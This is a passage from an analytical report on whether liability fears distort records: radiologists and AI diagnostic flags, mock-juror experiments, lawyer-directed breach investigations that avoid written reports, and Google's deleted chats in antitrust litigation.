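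That is consistent with distortion, but it does not show that worry about liability caused the deletion. Many respondents thought little of the software. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015), whose figures include two more responses, reports that 89% always used CAD for screening mammograms but 49% rarely or never relied on it. Siegel suspected that payment explained the gap, since CAD brought in an average of about $12 a study in many places. Radiologists who regarded the marks as mostly noise would have had little reason to save them even if nobody could sue, and professional bodies had not told them to.

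Siegel and Berlin still disagreed in 2015. Berlin compared CAD to an informal chat with a colleague, which is not part of the medical record and so, in his view, falls outside the law on spoliation. Siegel replied that radiologists don't bill for informal chats. He recommended keeping the CAD marks with the software version, so that nobody would confuse the original findings with what a later version might find.

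### How mock jurors judge a rejected flag

When radiologists argued about CAD, they were mostly guessing how jurors would react. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested those reactions with more than 1,300 American adults in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants read about a radiologist being sued over a missed diagnosis, which was a brain bleed for 652 of them and cancer for the other 682.

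The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI was wrong. Participants then answered a single question, which Cheng and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

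The researchers set the AI's false discovery rate, the proportion of its flags that are wrong, at 50%. They set its false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clears that are wrong, at 1%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient in each version.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
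|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag, the share of people who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when there was no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it did not significantly help the defence.

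When the AI had found the bleed, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once participants knew that half of its flags were wrong. In the cancer case, support fell by less than six points after participants learned the error rates, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the severity of the two cases differently.

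Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, so hearing about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it. This seems plausible, but the error rates may also reassure people too much. If both rates describe the same tool, a scan it flags has a 50% chance of being abnormal, compared with 1% for a scan it clears. A radiologist who knew this would have a strong reason to examine a flagged scan carefully.

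Real jurors would also hear far more evidence than these participants, including arguments about the software. The participants judged only the radiologist, whereas a jury can divide the blame, as one did between Tesla and a driver. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what one would decide.

Medical experts who evaluate other doctors' care may also penalize those who reject AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors to assess a fictional cancer doctor. The German doctors stood in for the independent medical experts on whom German courts usually rely. The patient came to harm in every version of the case, but the versions varied in whether the AI recommended a standard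 or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy and whether the doctor accepted or rejected its advice.

In two of the four versions, the doctor gave the patient a nonstandard dose. The AI had recommended that dose in one version and a standard dose in the other. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave the doctor an average of 5.16 when the dose matched the AI's recommendation and 4.74 when it did not. The German doctors also rated the doctor who had rejected the AI's recommendation significantly lower, while the German public made little distinction. Rejecting a recommendation can therefore count against a doctor even when other doctors judge the case, though choosing a dose is different from looking for a bleed.

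### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a follow-up study in *Nature Health* that tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected the verdict. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

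*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compared two versions of a malpractice case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading version. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI.

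In the double reading, the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Either difference could explain the more lenient verdict. A version in which both readings came after the AI's flag would help separate the two explanations.

To benefit from this in court, a practice would need to prove that the first reading took place, for example with a time-stamped preliminary opinion. Fear of liability could therefore produce a better diagnostic record. If the radiologist saw the bleed at first and then changed their mind because the AI had cleared the scan, the two opinions would reveal the change, which a single final report would not show. But a practice could also have its radiologists click through a hurried first reading just to create the time stamp, and the log would look much the same.

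Double reading takes longer, but without it radiologists may go along with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that the risk of disagreeing with AI and being wrong encourages radiologists not to disagree. Patients would then have unnecessary scans and tests, which is defensive medicine. The disagreement would never appear in a log because the radiologist had suppressed it.

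### Whether discarding the flag pays

These experiments compared a rejected flag with having no AI at all. They did not test what jurors think when they learn that a practice used AI and then deleted the result, so they don't show that a practice should discard every flag its radiologists reject.

Suppose, generously to the practice, that jurors treat a deleted result as if there had been no AI. In the bleed case, 56.3% would then side with the patient. If the practice keeps every result, the answer depends on how often the AI had caught the bleeds that radiologists missed. Calling that proportion *q*, the average share siding with the patient would be

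72.9*q* + 50.0(1 − *q*).

This exceeds 56.3 when *q* is above about 0.28. A practice whose AI catches more than 28% of the missed bleeds would therefore do better in court by deleting the results. But if jurors also hear the error rates, the average becomes

48.8*q* + 34.0(1 − *q*),

which is below 56.3 whatever *q* is. Keeping everything would then be the better legal strategy. In the cancer case, keeping everything is better only if *q* is below about 0.11 without the error rates, or 0.53 with them. These thresholds are rough because some of the underlying differences could be due to chance, and a real tool's error rates might be less helpful to the defence.

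Deleting the AI flags that radiologists rejected would destroy some of the evidence that could persuade a jury that rejecting one was reasonable. To work out how often the AI is wrong on its own patients, a practice has to keep the flags and find out which were correct. The manufacturer's figures might not be a good substitute, since performance can vary between hospitals.

A practice could instead keep the flag and attach a routine explanation to every rejection, such as "AI finding reviewed, not clinically significant". That would seem to follow Schafer's advice but reveal almost nothing about the radiologist's reasoning. Neither of Bernstein's experiments tested whether a written reason, routine or specific, would change jurors' minds.

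For current AI tools, the claim that liability leads practices to delete flags or add stock reasons rests more on advice and incentives than on observed behaviour. The closest evidence of deletion is the CAD survey, which is small and more than a decade old. Radiologists do worry about the record, though, and Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some at a European congress in March 2026 asked whether a disagreement with AI could be used against them. But the radiologist Hugh Harvey offered a simpler reason why few disagreements reach the manufacturer. He said busy radiologists won't search through documentation for an email address to report a single case.

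Workload would also encourage stock reasons. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI results with radiologists' reports for 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them (84%). Some concerned only the size or location of a nodule. A specialist who reviewed the discrepancies agreed with the original report in all but two scans. A radiologist who had to explain every such disagreement would probably soon start using a template, whether or not a lawyer encouraged it.

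### The example of dismissed alerts

Hospitals already ask staff why they rejected a computer's advice. In the Saudi study of medication alerts, the reason staff chose most often was "physician approved override". This may be accurate, since a doctor probably did approve the drug, but it records who took responsibility and leaves out why the alert was wrong or why the doctor accepted the risk.

To check whether an override reason is accurate, an investigator would have to compare it with what the chart showed at the time. If a doctor chose "patient has tolerated this drug before", the chart should contain an earlier prescription. This comparison would catch some false reasons, but it would miss cases where the reason was true and the doctor selected it only because it was first on the menu.

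Fear of liability could also help keep useless alerts switched on. If a hospital turns off an alert that would have prevented an injury, a plaintiff can point to that decision. Leaving an alert on causes thousands of small interruptions, but it would be very hard to prove that any one of them made a doctor overlook something important. This gives hospitals a reason to leave alerts on, but it doesn't show that they act on it. They may also keep an alert because it occasionally helps, or because nobody has time to review it.

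The same problem could arise with imaging AI. A practice that raises the threshold for a flag will have fewer false alarms, but it may later have to explain why the software scored an image as suspicious but displayed no flag. If the practice leaves the threshold low, it will accumulate rejected flags, a few of which will turn out to have been correct.

### What a fuller disagreement log could show

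If an investigator wants to know why a radiologist rejected the flag for the brain bleed, a record of the click alone shows only that the radiologist dismissed the AI's finding, and when. A fuller log would add the same diagnostic details as the sepsis log, such as the score and threshold, plus the scan and the area the software marked.

The marked area might be nowhere near the bleed, in which case the AI was right to flag the scan but misled the radiologist about why. The score might be barely above the threshold, in a range where nearly all of the department's flags are false. Or the score might be very high, on a clear image, with the bleed exactly where the software marked it. The click would be identical in all three cases, but the third would give much more reason to question the radiologist's judgement.

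Comparing many cases requires knowing their later outcomes. Harvey argues that trends matter more than single disagreements. If every radiologist in a department keeps rejecting the AI's findings, the AI probably has a problem. If only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist, but they could also be the best reader in the department. Two radiologists could each reject 100 flags, with the AI later proved right about one of the first radiologist's flags and ten of the second's. Their rejection counts would be the same, so only the outcomes would show that the second radiologist was wrong more often.

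The Royal College of Radiologists recommends in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) that departments track how often people and AI disagree and, where possible, check the AI against pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome. For *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, researchers assembled a similar record of the AI's score, the radiologist's decision to recall the patient, biopsy results, and features such as breast density, so they could look for patterns in what the AI and the radiologists had each missed.

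Reviewing disagreements can be quick. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the AI disagreed with the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays. An outside radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 X-rays (about one in every 113 disagreements) with important findings that the original reports had left out. If the hospitals had kept only the reports, someone would have had to reread all 25,104 X-rays to find those 47.

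Many of the other disagreements were not really about the diagnosis. The AI sometimes treated a report as discordant because the radiologist had used a general phrase, such as "known extensive disease", without listing each finding. A plaintiff's lawyer could present the log entry for such a disagreement as a warning that the radiologist ignored. If the log also contained the image and the report, the defence could use it to show that the radiologist and the AI had described the same disease differently.

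Outcomes are hardest to obtain for the flags that radiologists reject, which are the ones that matter most here. The patient may have no biopsy or further scan, so nobody learns whether the AI was right unless the disease gets worse. A small cancer might take years to become apparent. The practice would have to keep the flag long after the report was finished and connect it to records that another hospital may hold. Otherwise, the log would mostly confirm the radiologist's original opinion, and the few known outcomes would tend to be injuries that led to lawsuits. If the practice had also deleted the scores and images, the radiologist could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for rejecting a flag whose reliability nobody could assess anymore.

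## Cyber breach investigations directed by lawyers

When hackers break into a US company's network, a lawyer often decides whether the investigators write a report at all, whereas a radiologist who rejects an AI finding usually decides alone what to write about it. Some of these lawyers have told researchers they discourage written reports because of the risk of lawsuits. Several also say they became more cautious after recent court rulings, which makes this the closest available example of a before-and-after test of whether liability distorts records.

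### The report and the law firm

After a breach, a company often hires forensic investigators, who examine logs and copies of disks to find out how the hackers got in. A full report gives the root cause, a timeline, the extent of the intrusion and the repairs that would prevent a repeat. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes a report that the security firm Mandiant wrote for the bank Capital One after a hacker stole the data of 100 million customers in a 2019 breach. It covered all of these points, including which of the bank's defences had failed.

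A record showing that a server had missed six months of security updates helps IT staff diagnose a breach, but it also helps a lawyer trying to prove negligence.

Companies often have an outside law firm hire the investigators, usually under a three-way contract, hoping attorney-client privilege or work-product protection will cover the report. The security firm CrowdStrike said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

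Insurance reinforces the arrangement. Many cyber policies give customers an emergency number for a law firm, which then recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. Woods and colleagues found that one law firm had a relationship with about 80% of the 24 insurers they examined. Investigators who want more work have good reason to please such a firm. One investigator told the researchers that the lawyer, not the company under attack, was "the most important client".

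### Who the researchers interviewed

Both papers draw on the same 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022, with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. The first 29 interviews were mainly about how insurance works. The other 40 focused on legal advice, and 23 of those were with lawyers who handle breaches.

The researchers checked their insurance findings by presenting 12 general claims at an online workshop with 61 viewers, and dropped one after participants contradicted it. The lawyers indicated they would not join a workshop, so the researchers emailed a written summary to the people they had interviewed. Most replies were positive and led only to minor changes. This was a reasonable check on whether the researchers had understood people correctly, but it could not show whether those people had described their work accurately.

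The researchers also relied heavily on note-takers because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. Lawyers who advise clients not to put things in writing may have been wary of being recorded for the same reasons.

The sample included staff from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two major insurers. This covers the firms well, but the interviewees volunteered, so the interviews cannot establish how common any practice is. The researchers did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, and they list no IT staff from breached companies.

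### Reports that nobody writes

All 23 breach lawyers said that they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, though this would be true even of a lawyer who asked for one nine times in ten. About half went further and said that their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. Lawyers who specialized in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to do so.

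One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Other investigators said the frequency varied with the law firm and the incident.

Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company had been well protected. Several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if the company's security was extremely poor or a lawsuit was likely. One asked for full reports only when no personal information had been stolen, because nobody outside the company would then have a reason to demand the report.

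This selection could mislead anyone who relies on the reports that exist. Suppose 100 breaches occur, half at companies with strong security and half at companies with weak security. A particular safeguard was missing at 20% of the strong companies and 80% of the weak ones, or 50 companies in total. If lawyers allow a report for half of the strong companies but only a tenth of the weak ones, there will be 30 reports, and the safeguard will be missing in nine of them. An insurer who read every report would conclude that the safeguard was missing in 30% of breaches, when the true figure was 50%. These numbers are invented, but investigators described the same bias towards favourable cases.

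### Redrafting and dropped recommendations

Virtually all the lawyers said they worked with investigators on the wording of written reports, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some of this editing would improve any report. For example, a preliminary report on one company had described "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which is a broad judgement to make early in a technical investigation.

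Other edits removed findings. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. If it was, leaving that out would remove part of the explanation for the breach.

Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. One described investigators who offered nine ideas for improving security and were told, "that's great but don't put those in the report". The lawyer worried that the client would carry out only three, and that one of the other six would have stopped the next attack. A written list would then show a jury that the company had known what to do.

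Many lawyers thought that investigators could explain their recommendations as well by phone or in a presentation as in a written report. Most investigators disagreed. One pointed out that a company might have to block 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read aloud. Staff who heard a briefing may also leave before the company finishes the repairs. According to one investigator, IT directors can use a written report to get money for security, but not if only the lawyers receive it.

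A company may still learn a lot from an oral briefing, especially if the main lesson is to turn on a basic safeguard. The researchers did not measure whether companies that received written reports fixed more of their weaknesses or suffered fewer later breaches.

The lawyers' control over communication can also affect the investigation. Some lawyers required that a lawyer be copied on every email, though most let technical staff deal directly with investigators on routine matters. Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and employees who knew the network well were sometimes asked to leave a call once they had given their information. One investigator complained that evidence could disappear while a request passed through the lawyers.

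### What insurers and regulators receive

Insurers pay for many of these investigations but almost never see a written result. One of the largest US cyber insurers received a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but would not let them keep copies or take screenshots. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's risk assessment method from personal understanding, "not from real data".

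Fear of lawsuits explains only part of this secrecy. Lawyers worried that sharing a report would waive its legal protection, but some also thought an insurer might use it to deny the claim or raise the premium. Insurers mostly accepted the arrangement because they would have to pay for a lawsuit too, and some admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a forensic report. Insurers had also negotiated investigators' fees down, typically by about 30%, which may leave investigators less time to write reports.

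Lawyers cooperated more with regulators that had more power over the client. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, but thought it was not worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. A state insurance regulator could usually obtain information by threatening a company's licence. Another regulator asked for reports only "half-heartedly", because usually nobody had written one. A summary, however, was often enough to establish whether a company had broken the law.

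### The Capital One and Rutter's rulings

Capital One had followed the usual advice. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the breach. Mandiant agreed to work under the lawyers' direction and sent its report to Debevoise first. Customers who sued the bank still demanded a copy.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's forensic report in May 2020. The judge accepted that a lawsuit had been likely during the investigation, but concluded that Mandiant would have written the same report anyway. National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* reports that a district judge upheld the order a month later.

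Several facts counted against the bank. It already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it first paid for the investigation from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It had also shared the report with many non-legal employees, external auditors and regulators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

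The second ruling came in July 2021 and concerned Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. Two security alerts in May 2019 had suggested that someone might be using stolen credentials. Rutter's hired a law firm the same day, and the firm hired the investigators Kroll the next day. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that neither privilege nor work-product protection covered Kroll's report.

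Under the contract, Kroll would determine whether a breach had occurred. The judge reasoned that Rutter's could not have expected a lawsuit over a breach before it knew that a breach had occurred. Rutter's vice president of technology also testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work regardless.

Under this reasoning, a company that has just received an alert faces an awkward choice. It can honestly state in the contract that nobody yet knows what happened, or it can emphasize future lawsuits and have a better chance of protecting the report.

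### Whether the rulings changed behaviour

One lawyer told the researchers that investigators had produced written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in 25% or fewer since. Another had received no reports from investigators since the ruling, "because I tell them not to". Investigators also said they now write fewer reports. One blamed both rulings for making clients afraid of a good investigation.

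This is stronger evidence of distortion than the radiologists' fears about archived CAD marks, because lawyers described a specific change and gave their reason for it. The rulings made it more likely that a plaintiff would read the report, without making companies liable for anything new, which is close to the effect a researcher would want to isolate.

It is still far from a controlled test. The estimates come from memory, and many of the lawyers thought the rulings were wrong, which might have led them to exaggerate the damage. Before 2020, courts had already ordered companies to hand over breach reports. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, was also becoming more common. A company trying to restore its files may be less interested in a long report than one whose customers' data has been stolen.

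A forensic firm could help settle the question by comparing the share of its US investigations that ended in a written report before and after May 2020, separating ransomware from data theft. It could then do the same for clients in countries where plaintiffs have much weaker rights to demand documents. If reports became rarer only in the United States, ransomware and tighter budgets would be poor explanations.

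### Later cases and the advice that followed

According to McGuireWoods (2021), only a handful of companies had won work-product protection for a breach investigation by September 2021. Many later rulings have also gone against companies. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* discuss most of the following cases. Debevoise had advised Capital One.

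| Case | Did the court protect the report? | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Yes | Separate legal and business investigations |
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | Report went first to outside lawyers |
| Premera, 2017 | No | Investigators' task stayed the same after lawyers took charge |
| Capital One, 2020 | No | Existing contract, business budget, wide circulation |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | No | Report went to IT staff and the FBI |
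| Marriott, 2021 | Yes | New contract for a specific legal task |
| Rutter's, 2021 | No | Investigators had to find out whether a breach had occurred |
| McMenamins, 2023 | No | Report was the only meaningful analysis and gave no legal advice |

Much of what makes a report useful for improving security also makes it harder to keep confidential. Technical explanations and recommendations suggest that the report has a business purpose, as does circulating it to the people who run the network. A company that wants confidentiality therefore has a reason to make its report less useful.

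Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites a 2023 case in which a court held that American Medical Collection Agency had waived work-product protection for its full forensic report by disclosing a short summary of it. In 2024, another court counted it against Samsung that an analysis had been widely circulated.

A more recent ruling, on an internal investigation at FirstEnergy, may help companies. The court protected material that also served business purposes, provided that the company would not have produced it in similar form without the threat of a lawsuit. The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), written by lawyers who defend companies after breaches, argues that the ruling strengthens those companies' position. The article also predicts that plaintiffs will keep challenging them, and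 recommends treating an incident as a legal event from the start. If courts apply the ruling generously to breaches, lawyers may become more willing to request written reports. But following the article's recommendation could also give lawyers even more control over investigations.

Law firms' published advice resembles what the researchers heard in interviews. Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies assume privilege will not apply and save substantive updates for phone calls. Hinshaw's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* recommends considering whether investigators should write a report at all. Debevoise advises keeping repairs out of the investigators' scope of work.

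Clients do not always follow such advice, however. Debevoise favours two parallel investigations, one for the lawyers and one for the business, as does Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*. That could protect the legal analysis and still give engineers a full account. But none of the lawyers in the interviews endorsed running two investigations to protect confidentiality, mainly because they thought it unnecessary and too expensive. Target had a particular reason to run two, because the payment card industry required an independent investigation of its breach.

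### The lawyers' defence

Shumaker denies that the aim is to hide damaging facts, arguing that confidentiality lets people discuss a problem candidly without worrying that a plaintiff will later quote them out of context. This traditional argument for privilege would be persuasive if lawyers trusted the protection enough to let people write candidly. Many of the lawyers interviewed did not, so their clients often had no candid document.

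Lawyers make a better case for caution early in an investigation, when first guesses are often wrong. In one incident, hackers had compromised the IT director's computer, and the chief executive assumed that this was how they had got in. Timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun earlier. An email confidently blaming the IT director would have been unfair, and a plaintiff could have used it. This is a good reason to label early theories as provisional, but not to leave out the final explanation.

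Some recommendations are also less valuable than investigators suggest. Lawyers complained about generic lists of recommendations that investigators had copied from earlier reports, included to sell more services, or written without noticing that the client had already made the changes. Lawyers can help with tasks that technical staff may handle badly, such as working out whom the company must notify. A small company with no plan for an attack probably benefits from an experienced team that already works together.

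The two sides also disagree about how likely a lawsuit is. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers exaggerate the danger, since most incidents never lead to a suit and few suits reach discovery. They suspect that some law firms emphasize confidentiality partly to protect their own business. But Greenberg Traurig says lawsuits have increased dramatically since 2020, possibly because a California law lets plaintiffs claim $100 to $750 per affected resident without proving a larger loss. For a breach affecting 100,000 Californians, that would total $10 million to $75 million. A lawyer could reasonably worry about a claim that size even if it were unlikely.

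### Protecting the report and disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for incident response that would not depend on hiring a lawyer. It would begin with the breach and cover the company's internal discussions as well as the investigators' report. A company could share the report with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the protection. Plaintiffs could still obtain security audits done before the breach.

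In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts about the breach in a standard form. One option is to extend a 2022 federal law on attacks against critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications. The law requires companies to report the dates of an incident, the systems affected, the weaknesses the attackers used and the defences in place. A more ambitious option would require companies to preserve server logs, disk images and other evidence through a separate process, and to give it to plaintiffs during discovery.

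Suppose attackers entered through a server that had missed a security update, and an engineer had emailed a warning about it months earlier. Plaintiffs could still obtain the email because it predated the breach, and the compulsory disclosure would identify the server's weakness. They could also question the manager who had ignored the warning. The investigators' opinion of that manager would stay confidential, but the plaintiffs would have most of what they needed.

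The proposal would work less well if nobody had written a warning and only a detailed technical analysis could show that the company had set up its network carelessly. The company could fill in the standard form accurately without mentioning the careless setup. Plaintiffs would need the raw evidence and an expert to interpret it, and some logs might be gone by the time they sued. The more ambitious version would therefore preserve accountability much better. Merely extending the 2022 law might do little for injured customers, because companies report to the Department of Homeland Security and the law assures them that reporting will not make them liable.

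As with a legal shield for AI scribe transcripts, plaintiffs would lose nothing if the company would not have written the report without the privilege. But they would lose access to reports like Capital One's, which courts currently order companies to hand over.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act similarly protects hospitals' analysis while leaving the original records open to plaintiffs, and there is little evidence that it led staff to report more. A privilege for breach reports might have a larger effect, because the lawyers who discourage these reports say they do so for fear of disclosure. But it would not remove the fear that an insurer will read the report and refuse to pay. The researchers hope insurers will demand reports once sharing is safe, so lawmakers might also need to limit how insurers can use them against customers.

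### AI audits and tests

The interviews ended in 2022, and neither paper examined AI audits. The nearest equivalent in the studies is a security test that a company commissions before anything has gone wrong. Most of the breach lawyers took steps to keep such tests confidential, although several doubted that a court would uphold that confidentiality. One had hired a team to try to break into a client's systems, and the results were terrible. The lawyer told the team, "we don't want a final report, just keep this in draft form". Others toned down alarming language or tried to prevent reports that marked serious weaknesses in red.

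Most interviewees nevertheless thought companies would keep testing. The benefits are large, and a test is unlikely to find the exact weakness that a hacker later uses. Weak legal protection therefore seems to do less damage before an incident than after one, when a lawsuit is a much more immediate possibility.

Court decisions about security audits suggest how privilege might apply to AI. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014, a court found that they were a normal part of its business, even though lawyers had supervised them. A court would probably view a hospital's regular check on the accuracy of its sepsis software the same way. But when lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's hired a consultant solely to help them judge whether the company complied with payment card rules, another court protected communications with the consultant.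 Similarly, a company might protect an assessment that its lawyers commissioned to decide whether a hiring model broke discrimination law.

This shows that companies could run some AI audits under privilege, but it doesn't show that they commonly do. Researchers could find out by asking AI auditors who hires them, who receives their findings, and how often clients ask them to leave a report in draft.

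A review after an AI system has caused harm would be closer to a breach investigation. If a hospital's lawyers commissioned a review of the failed sepsis alert, the patient's lawyers could still obtain the software's log, but the explanation of the failure might be given only by phone. The hospital could instead try to protect a written review under the 2005 Act, which companies outside healthcare cannot use. An organization without that option faces the same difficulty as Capital One. The staff who set the alert threshold and the muting period most need to read the review, but sending it to them would weaken the argument that it was written for the lawyers.

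## Deleted chats at Google and the discovery of AI prompts and transcripts

Unlike the breach lawyers, who told researchers from memory why they had discouraged written reports, Google's employees often gave their reasons at the time, in chat messages that later reached a court. For years the company's internal chat system deleted conversations after 24 hours unless someone turned on a setting called history. According to the Justice Department's *The United States’ Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023), Google violated its duty to preserve chats from May 2019 until February 2023, when it began saving them. Three federal judges criticized Google for the deletions in antitrust cases, which concern the abuse of market power, but only one imposed a penalty.

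### What Google told its staff

In September 2008 Kent Walker, now Google's chief legal officer, sent staff a memo asking them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". He also announced that instant messages would be "off the record" by default, to help avoid "inadvertent retention". A later training course, "Communicate with Care", gave the example of an employee about to email a colleague on a sensitive subject. It recommended an off-the-record chat instead, because Google did not keep those chats the way it kept emails. General Motors, by contrast, advised engineers on which words to avoid.

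Many employees followed the advice. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* collects court filings in which one employee calls chat history "a liability" and another wants to avoid leaving a "trail of us talking about waivers". Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* includes a message proposing a conversation with history off and without a particular colleague. The government said the colleague was left out because he was under a legal hold.

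Some staff also copied lawyers on emails, hoping that attorney-client privilege would cover them. Emily Garber, a Google lawyer, called this "fake privilege" in testimony. Chief executive Sundar Pichai testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential.

Lawyers suing Google selected most of these messages, so they don't show how a typical employee behaved. Not every request for secrecy was about lawsuits, either. Judge James Donato's findings quote a warning not to share sensitive information in a chat room because its content was "searchable/discoverable". A fuller version in the plaintiffs' brief ends with "within the corp", which suggests the writer was worried about colleagues. But another employee warned that chat history "could go into court", which is hard to explain except as fear of litigation.

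The plaintiffs in the advertising case also tried to show how many chats had been deleted. For at least two trial witnesses, the volume of substantive chats that Google produced rose eightfold once automatic deletion stopped. If these witnesses wrote at about the same rate throughout, roughly seven-eighths of their earlier chats were gone. The comparison doesn't show whether they became more guarded once Google was saving everything, or moved their most sensitive conversations to video calls.

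The messages are better evidence of distortion than the breach lawyers' accounts or the radiologists' survey because they record a motive at the time of the decision. However, they concern competition law, and none is about an AI failure.

### Three judges and one penalty

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. That October, Google told Donato that it had taken all appropriate steps to preserve evidence. In fact, it had left employees under a legal hold to decide for each chat whether to turn history on, and it never checked whether they did.

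In March 2023 Donato found that Google could have switched history on for all of those employees. Google had claimed that it couldn't, which he called "not truthful". He concluded that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the case, and made it pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue. He put off deciding on any further penalty until more of the evidence was in, and eventually told jurors that they could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google, although he thought the evidence would have justified requiring them to assume it. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. In a post-trial order, the court again called the failure to preserve the chats wilful (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025).

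| Judge and case | View of Google's conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| James Donato, app store | Google intended to keep chats out of the lawsuit | Legal costs, and jurors could assume the worst |
| Amit Mehta, search | Google went to surprising lengths to avoid a paper trail | None, because the missing chats did not affect the outcome |
| Leonie Brinkema, advertising | The conduct "may well be sanctionable" | None, because other evidence was enough to find Google liable |

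Mehta did not mean to excuse Google. According to Legal Dive, he warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril" and might not escape a penalty next time. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes the phrase from Brinkema and covers a later case in which plaintiffs have again asked for a penalty.

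Brinkema also explained that Google's default setting usually left the government no individual decision to investigate, because Google deleted chats unless someone saved them. If Google had saved chats unless someone deleted them, the government could have found a deleted chat and asked the person who deleted it why.

### Google's defence

Google argued it had taken reasonable steps and that the law does not demand perfection. The plaintiffs in the Epic case already had a huge collection of contracts, emails, presentations and transaction data, and Google said they could only speculate that the chats would have added anything. It also said antitrust cases depend more on the effects of a company's conduct than on its motives. In the search case, Google told reporters it had produced over 4 million documents, according to Legal Dive.

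The number of documents does little to show that Google's opponents had enough evidence, as Google claims, because staff had moved some of their most candid discussions out of email. But the government won the search and advertising cases without the missing chats, which gives the claim some support.

Much of the conduct in the Epic case happened years before the lawsuit, and Google argued, more convincingly, that its normal policy allowed it to delete the chats then. Deleting them was lawful if no earlier dispute required Google to keep them. But this doesn't excuse the deletions that continued after Epic sued, or after the Justice Department's case created a separate duty to preserve chats.

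### Why the penalties may be too weak

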